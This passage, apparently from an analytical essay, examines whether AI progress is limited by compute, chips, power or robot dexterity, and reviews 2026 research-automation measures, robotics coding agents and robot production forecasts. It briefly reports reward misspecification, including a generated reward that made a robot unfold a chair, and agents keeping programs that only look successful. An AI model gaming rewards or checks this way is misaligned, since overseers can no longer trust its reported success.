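Ten times the labour roughly doubles or triples the pace for every value of $\rho$ in the table, but with much more labour the pace depends heavily on $\rho$. The most extreme case is $\rho$ at minus infinity, which describes the imaginary laboratory that still finished five experiments a week when a model supplied ten thousand ideas.

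Epoch AI's article on broad automation takes a value of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. It concludes that a software loop would stop before efficiency improved tenfold, and that someone would then have to do "the physical work of obtaining more GPUs", the chips that train models. It also notes that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have automated much research over the decades without causing explosive progress.

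Forethought thinks −0.4 is too pessimistic for AI research, for several reasons:

- Studies of factories measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed, as a median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.
- What research needs is experiments, and better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability on the same chips.
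- The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold change.

One objection to the point that experiments can need less compute is that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that the number of near-full-size experiments didn't strictly limit progress, but it doesn't show that researchers could do without them.

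Forethought's own guess is that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0. It puts the chance of a software explosion, in which better software alone has the same effect within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training, at 10–40%.

Direct evidence doesn't settle whether computing limits AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If researchers need raw computing power, this pattern suggests that computing and labour replace each other easily, with $\rho$ at about 0.6, and that limited computing wouldn't cap the pace of research. But models also grew, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's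 wages. If researchers need full-size experiments, the same data suggest that extra labour is almost useless without extra computing.

The two models produce opposite results from the same 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either model's result.

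*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a better test, which is to give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their progress. According to an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post also calculates that allowing for limited computing power cuts the returns to extra research labour by about two thirds. That would put the returns below the level needed for a self-sustaining loop.

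### How much of its own research AI did in 2026

AI companies now publish some measures of how much of their research AI does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude led or did large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the measure as a prototype index that Anthropic built from internal records, including Slack messages.

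The 26% share doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If that share had taken no time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.35 times ($1/0.74$). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

Other measures are just as hard to convert into a pace. Cunningham and colleagues report the following:

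- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines aren't necessarily more progress, especially if people can't check them quickly enough.
- In one Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 1.4 to 2 times.
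- When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Spending on coding agents rose too. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's use cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August. A company wouldn't pay that much for something it considered useless, but the figure doesn't measure research output.

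Outsiders have been more cautious. METR (2026) thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI does all of it. FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached. In October, Epoch AI answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

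None of the weaknesses in these reports is an inability to manipulate physical objects. In the two case studies behind the article from AI as Normal Technology, agents did all the engineering needed to run experiments on unpublished research questions, but their judgement fell short, and the original researchers rejected both results.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Their rough calculation comes to the following:

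1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. So each doubling of efficiency has needed about twice the effort of the last one.
2. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the productivity of research. That requires a gain of about 15% per point ($\ln 2 / 4.5 \approx 0.15$).
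4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff really did become four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9% per point ($\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.087$).

At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, as in the slowing example above. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers, AI was speeding up its own development, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration without more people and computers.

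This conclusion is sensitive to the growth estimates, though. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If so, and if research effort grew at the same rate as before, each 1% of extra effort would have raised efficiency by about 2.1% ($\ln 10 / \ln 3$). The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold growth in coding suggests that research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

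The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from almost no use to a great deal, so the latest models probably contribute more per point. In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, at a time when agents mostly find the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

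### Chips, memory and power

If better software can't do everything, AI progress needs more computers, and these are certainly physical. The world's total AI computing power was growing by about 3.3 times a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that growth stopped, some better algorithms would be of little use, because many recent improvements work best in very large training runs. The paper gives an extreme example in which ability $C$ depends on the quality of the algorithms $A$ and the training computing $T$:

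$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, ability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, because there isn't enough computing to use the better algorithms. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that need more computing because computing was growing. If that growth stopped, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

A shortage of chips or power is still different from a shortage of dexterity. One can test whether dexterity is the bottleneck by asking whether perfectly dexterous robots would end the wait for chips or power.

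Better robotic hands mostly wouldn't speed up the production of AI chips. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and these companies can't quickly make more than their factories allow. Inside a modern chip factory, machines already carry the silicon wafers along overhead rails in sealed boxes. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over months, and most of that time is spent on chemical and optical processing or waiting for a machine. Better hands would help more with building the factory and installing its equipment, although the equipment makers' output is limited too.

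Electricity is similar. A data centre may have to wait for a grid connection, a turbine or a permit. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. More dexterous robots would not have removed that opposition. Cunningham and colleagues also mention money as a possible limit, since companies can't keep multiplying their spending every year.

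AI research depends on manual work most in construction. A data centre needs electricians, pipefitters and people to install the racks, and a shortage of these workers can delay it. But computing power has more than tripled each year with people doing this work, so relying on manual work hasn't prevented very fast growth. Robots might allow even faster growth, depending on how quickly companies could build them.

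In one of Anthropic's scenarios, shortages of energy and chips slow AI down. The Decoder reports that the company considers this unlikely because its measurements show no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, since a shortage needn't show up in the trend before it begins.

### Better research or wider automation?

Epoch AI's article predicts that AI will have most of its effect by doing ordinary work across the economy rather than research. It estimates that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in buildings and equipment produced around half. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is much more to gain from automating other work.

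Much of that ordinary work is manual. The argument is strong as a claim about economic value but weaker as a claim about AI abilities, because a company could greatly improve its models without much effect on national productivity, at least for a while. The article's claim that AI research will run short of computers depends on the value of $\rho$, which national productivity figures don't measure.

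In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI compressing decades of progress in biology into a few years. But he lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some problems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back a lot at first, but he expects intelligent systems to find ways round many of them over time.

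A lack of hands isn't one of the five, because Amodei assumes that an AI system could direct existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He therefore accepts much of the pace claim but rejects the connection claim. The speed of the outside world matters less in AI research than in biology because researchers don't have to wait for cells, but a training run can still take weeks or months.

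### Do physical skills grow at the same speed?

Even if AI research doesn't require physical manipulation, the resulting models may not improve at manipulation as fast as they improve at mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into research. A model could therefore become much better at programming, which would make the next model better still, while barely improving at folding laundry.

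The difference comes mainly from feedback and data. A computer can test a program in seconds, but a robot that tries to fit a lid on a jar gets one slow result per attempt, and somebody has to record the forces on its fingers. Software research could therefore run at full speed while progress in physical skill was still limited by how fast these recordings could be collected.

Some general AI progress probably carries over to physical manipulation. GPT-6 Astra could reach for objects that GPT-5.5 mostly missed, but it remained poor at precise alignment. This is roughly what we would expect if general improvements help with seeing and planning sooner than with contact.

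Better algorithms could also reduce how much physical data a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to raise its test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. A robot that could learn to fit lids from ten attempts instead of ten thousand would need very little recorded data. Searching for such an algorithm requires no physical manipulation, but someone would have to test it on a real jar to find out whether it worked.

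## How fast could capable AI bring about capable robots?

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that good robots will follow soon afterwards. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, for example, superintelligent systems would soon "solve robotics", and an industrial explosion would follow, meaning extremely rapid growth in factories and machines. The argument goes roughly like this:

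1. An AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer can also learn to drive a robot.
2. If the robot is too weak or clumsy, the AI designs a better one.
3. If the AI needs practice, it gets it from simulators and working robots, or finds a way to learn from less data.
4. Factories make the robots in huge numbers, and the robots help to build more factories.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of physical AI, think different kinds of action need different abilities, so robotics is not a single problem to be solved. They expect models to acquire these abilities gradually as companies train and use them in the real world. If so, some abilities could come quickly while others take years.

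### Can a clever enough model just drive the robot?

In support of step 1, a reader commented at Inference Magazine that people can operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot fairly well after a few hours, so an AI that couldn't do the same would hardly count as superintelligent. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later for surgery and underwater construction. These machines could do skilled work as soon as a skilled person was controlling them.

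This is good evidence that many robots lack a good controller rather than a good body. But the argument partly assumes its conclusion, because Binder asks what happens once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, which includes operating a robot from a screen. Such an AI could control robots more or less by definition. The AI that first speeds up AI research might not be able to do all of that work. By late 2026, the best models could prove new theorems but still failed at most precise tasks with a robot arm, so skilled robot control could come years after automated research.

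### What AI agents already do for robots

A model that is too slow or imprecise to control a robot directly can still write software that controls one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys coding agents that do this. One of them, ASPIRE, writes a program for a simulated arm, runs it, compares images from before and after each step, and fixes whatever went wrong. It then saves the fix for use on other tasks. Debugging this way and reusing fixes raised ASPIRE's average success rate from 14% to 62% on a benchmark that changes the layout or goal of familiar tasks.

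Newer language models helped even more. On three groups of these tasks, repeated debugging alone reached 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 96–99% with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The agent had practised each task from other starting positions, and both practice and testing were in simulation. But the improvement didn't require retraining a robot policy, so general AI progress can carry over to robots quickly when there is a good simulator.

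Agents can also help train policies. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to write the reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour. Eureka, an early system, had a language model write 16 reward functions at a time, trained a policy on each, and had the model use the results to write better ones. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks. A successor, DrEureka, also chose how much to vary the simulator's settings. A robot dog trained this way walked at 1.83 metres per second in the real world, compared with 1.32 for one trained with the human design.

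Agents have also started to produce training data for robots. In PyRUA-DataFarm, a 2026 system, a coding agent watches one recording from the real robot, rebuilds the task in a simulator and writes a program that completes it. A video model then makes the simulated runs look like camera footage. On five real tasks with two arms, policies trained on 100 of these runs succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on 100 teleoperated recordings. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the scores were 87 and 46. Setting up a task costs about $21 in language-model use and each further run costs 80 cents, so 100 runs cost about $100. This could ease the shortage of robot data for tasks that simulators handle well, but five tasks are too few to show how many tasks that includes.

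*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI as a robotics researcher, and it used real robots throughout. People first helped coding agents build safety limits for the arms, a program that judged each attempt, and a routine for putting the objects back. The agents then worked alone. They read research papers, changed the training code, tried the new policy on the robot and studied its failures. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie.

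That figure includes up to eight retries. If the nine attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of them would also reach about 99% ($1 - 0.6^9 \approx 0.99$). The task was also harder in the real world than in simulation. All three agents wrote control programs that pushed a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of the three failed on the real arm.

Adding robots sped up the work less than proportionally. With eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each, the time needed for the block task fell from about five hours to two. The agents spent more time reading one another's work, so each robot was idle for longer, and the number of tokens used per success rose steeply.

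### Knowing whether it worked

A programmer can usually check code by running the tests that came with it, but a robot's work in a kitchen comes with no such tests. Li and colleagues think that trustworthy evidence about what a program did is becoming the limiting factor. In one comparison of 13 image-based detectors of failed attempts, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. An agent that uses such a detector to pick its best program will sometimes keep one that only looks successful. Badly written rewards cause similar problems. One system wrote a reward for folding a chair that instead encouraged the robot to unfold it.

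Better models should fix part of this. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 28,000 simulated attempts by coding agents and found that the agents often had enough information about a failure but made the wrong change. A smarter agent could presumably do better with the same information. But it couldn't make up for a camera that didn't capture the failure, and it would still have to run the robot to find out whether the change worked.

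These agents haven't yet produced a loop that speeds itself up, as the software feedback loop might. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), another survey, finds that most self-improving robots get better at tasks while their method of improvement stays the same. Few systems update the method, and even fewer have been shown to improve more effectively as a result.

### Better hands, or different work?

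Step 2 is harder to speed up by thinking. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, whereas the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 and the Shadow, a well-known five-fingered robot hand, only 4. Part of the problem is that electric motors work poorly when made small enough for a finger. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding possible replacements, including artificial muscles that contract when a current passes through them, as well as new kinds of electronic skin.

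An AI could suggest materials and the best places to put the sensors. But somebody still has to make the skin, and the most reliable way to test its durability is to use it hard for a month. Inference Magazine expects AI to reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them. How much AI can speed up hardware design depends mainly on how good simulations get. If they could accurately predict wear and manufacturing problems, the work would become mostly computational, but current simulators still don't reliably model a gripper holding a wet mug.

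Binder thinks this matters less than it seems, because most work doesn't require a human-like hand. Amputees farm and weld with hook prostheses that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers can also bolt a tool straight onto a robot's arm, or redesign a factory so that fewer parts need delicate handling.

A rough task-by-task count supports this. In the occupations needed to make robots, factories and power plants, more than half of the work is either unnecessary in an automated plant or something a remote worker could do. Another 14% is reading instruments or operating machines such as cranes. About a third requires movement and dexterity, and half of that takes place in factories, where engineers control the surroundings. The hardest jobs are installation and repair, especially routing floppy cables and connecting out-of-sight parts by feel. The count only covers what the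 jobs involve, and much of that work has never been done by a robot.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Inference Magazine is right that today's hardware can't do everything people do with their hands, which is the standard for replacing all physical work. Binder's argument only requires robots to do enough of this work to build more robots, and people could do the rest. I find Binder's lower standard more relevant to how fast robot numbers could grow, though the higher one matters more to a household that wants a robot to button a child's coat.

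### People as an AI's hands

AI may not have to wait for robots if people will do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers; in the second, robots run whole factories by themselves; and in the third, extremely small machines build things at the scale of atoms.

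In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that this advice could roughly double each worker's productivity and that better management could triple firms' output. Output could double again if office workers displaced by AI moved into manual work. The combined increase is a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X".

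This is a one-off gain, and the estimate seems high. The factor of three comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, but some of that advantage is presumably due to better machines or better products, which good instructions won't provide. Manual skill also takes practice. In the laboratory trial described earlier, access to mid-2025 language models didn't clearly help beginners complete the core tasks, although a better model giving constant advice might help more.

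People could still keep the last few unautomated tasks from limiting output by moving to them from other work. Binder gives the example of an economy in which people must still do one task in 20. If all the other workers moved to those tasks, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people.

This assumes that the workers can get to the work and learn to do it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the tasks are spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. He also hopes nobody would put up with such a society.

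### Robots that build robots

Forethought expects physical growth to start later than growth in AI abilities, and to be slower. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A company can also copy a model millions of times as soon as training ends, but it has to build each robot.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year, using today's physical technology. It gets there by two routes:

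- *From factories.* American manufacturing adds $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of machines and buildings it uses. If all that value went into more machines and buildings, they would double in about two years. AI management might make this two to four times as fast.
- *From wages.* A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back down to about one.

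Both calculations assume robots that can already do what a person can, so they don't estimate when such robots will arrive. They are also very rough, and an appendix to the same note gives "a few years" instead of one.

Forethought thinks the doubling time could fall to days or weeks in the third stage. Its evidence is that fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. That shows what is physically possible for animals. But rats eat food that other organisms have already made, and they don't need chip factories to reproduce, as robots would.

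Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage more carefully, using government tables that list what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Today the country consumes about four fifths of what it produces, because extra factories would have no workers. If machines could do all the work and nearly everything produced went into building more machines, output would double about once a year. If half were reinvested, doubling would take 20 months.

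The first doubling would take longer, because the automated part of the economy starts from almost nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models this with an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share $s$ of the existing economy's output each year. If the sector alone grows at rate $g$, and each dollar of yearly output requires $k$ dollars of capital, it matches the existing economy after

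$$t = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{g\,k}{s}\right)\ \text{years.}$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the sector would double every year by itself, so $g \approx 0.69$. Investing 5% of the existing economy's output gives 5.4 years, and investing 20% gives 3.5 years, so quadrupling the investment shortens the time by less than two years.

Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* object that advanced chip production may be too complex to double every year. The reply is that chips account for only a small share of the capital and that more spending can make up for long delays. But an input that makes up a small share of the cost can still hold up production, just as a carmaker can't sell a car without door locks, even though they cost very little. The tables record what industries bought, so they can't show how fast the makers of the most advanced chip equipment could expand.

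Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is, according to a note on the Effective Altruism Forum posted with an interview of him (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). I agree, because the tables don't show when AI will be able to do the work.

### Gears, batteries and factories

Robot makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Factories also made about 570,000 robot arms, a mature product whose output doubles only every eight years. Some humanoids are no longer expensive. Binder gives a price of around $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000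 for its full-size Optimus.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates what converted car factories could do. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80. If half of that capacity by weight carried over, the factories could make

$$\frac{90\ \text{million} \times 1{,}500}{80} \times 0.5 \approx 840\ \text{million robots a year,}$$

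which Todd rounds to a billion, perhaps within five years. This is a reasonable check on raw industrial capacity, but cars don't contain the parts that are scarcest in robots.

Those parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière count about three million planetary reducers a year, and six in a typical humanoid. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, which is about 30 times the 2025 output but far short of Todd's billion. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more, which would make the shortage worse.

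Batteries are much less of a problem. The world makes about two billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, so a million humanoids with two kilowatt-hours each would use 0.1% of that. Raw materials don't seem to be an early limit either, though oil would run short much sooner than metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings of the economy, which would slow growth only slightly.

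Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take six to ten months. None of these limits looks permanent. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding production.

### Thirteen doublings

Growing from 100,000 robots to one billion means multiplying by 10,000. That takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ doublings, so the result depends almost entirely on how long each one takes:

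| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Latest doubling of all robots (Forethought) | 80 years |
| 2 years | Past growth of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars (Forethought) | 27 years |
| 1 year | Robots that build robots (Forethought) | 13 years |
| 6 months | Humanoid production, 2022–25 (Denain and Rivière) | 7 years |
| 6 weeks | Rats (Forethought) | 1.5 years |

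The doubling time could shorten as production grows, because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots, a range it takes from other industries because it has no trustworthy data for robots. If the first doubling takes a year, the number of robots would reach a billion in about two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, and in a little over eight years if it doubles after every five.

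Breakdowns would slow growth in the number of robots. If robots lasted only a year, a population of a billion would need a billion replacements a year just to stay level. Lee gives the example of an elbow motor that wears out after a week, which would make a robot useless to most businesses even if it were clever and cheap.

### Robot forecasts

Forecasters who have thought a lot about this still disagree by decades. Cotra and Lee give odds on "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing even if every person died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, partly because she expects AI to improve a lot in general and partly because a superintelligent system might find a route that doesn't need ordinary robots. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Both forecasts are personal judgements,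 and self-sufficient AI is a much harder goal than building a useful robot.

Denain and Rivière make more specific production forecasts for a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Extending the 2022–25 trend would give about 75 million in 2031. The lower numbers seem more believable because they account for factories and reducers, but they leave out any help from robots or superintelligent AI. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière released a set of robot questions with the forecasting platform Metaculus, so there should eventually be a public record of forecasts to compare with what happens.

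Earlier forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Six years before the interview, Lee saw Starship's delivery robots, which are essentially boxes on wheels, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back. Benjie Holson, by contrast, judged the household tasks in his 2025 robot Olympics to be beyond current systems, and within a few months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers.

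Cotra and Lee agree on some of what to watch. Cotra wants graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. Lee cares most about cost and repairs. He says that if cheap, reliable humanoids started to spread quickly, even with bad hands, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong.
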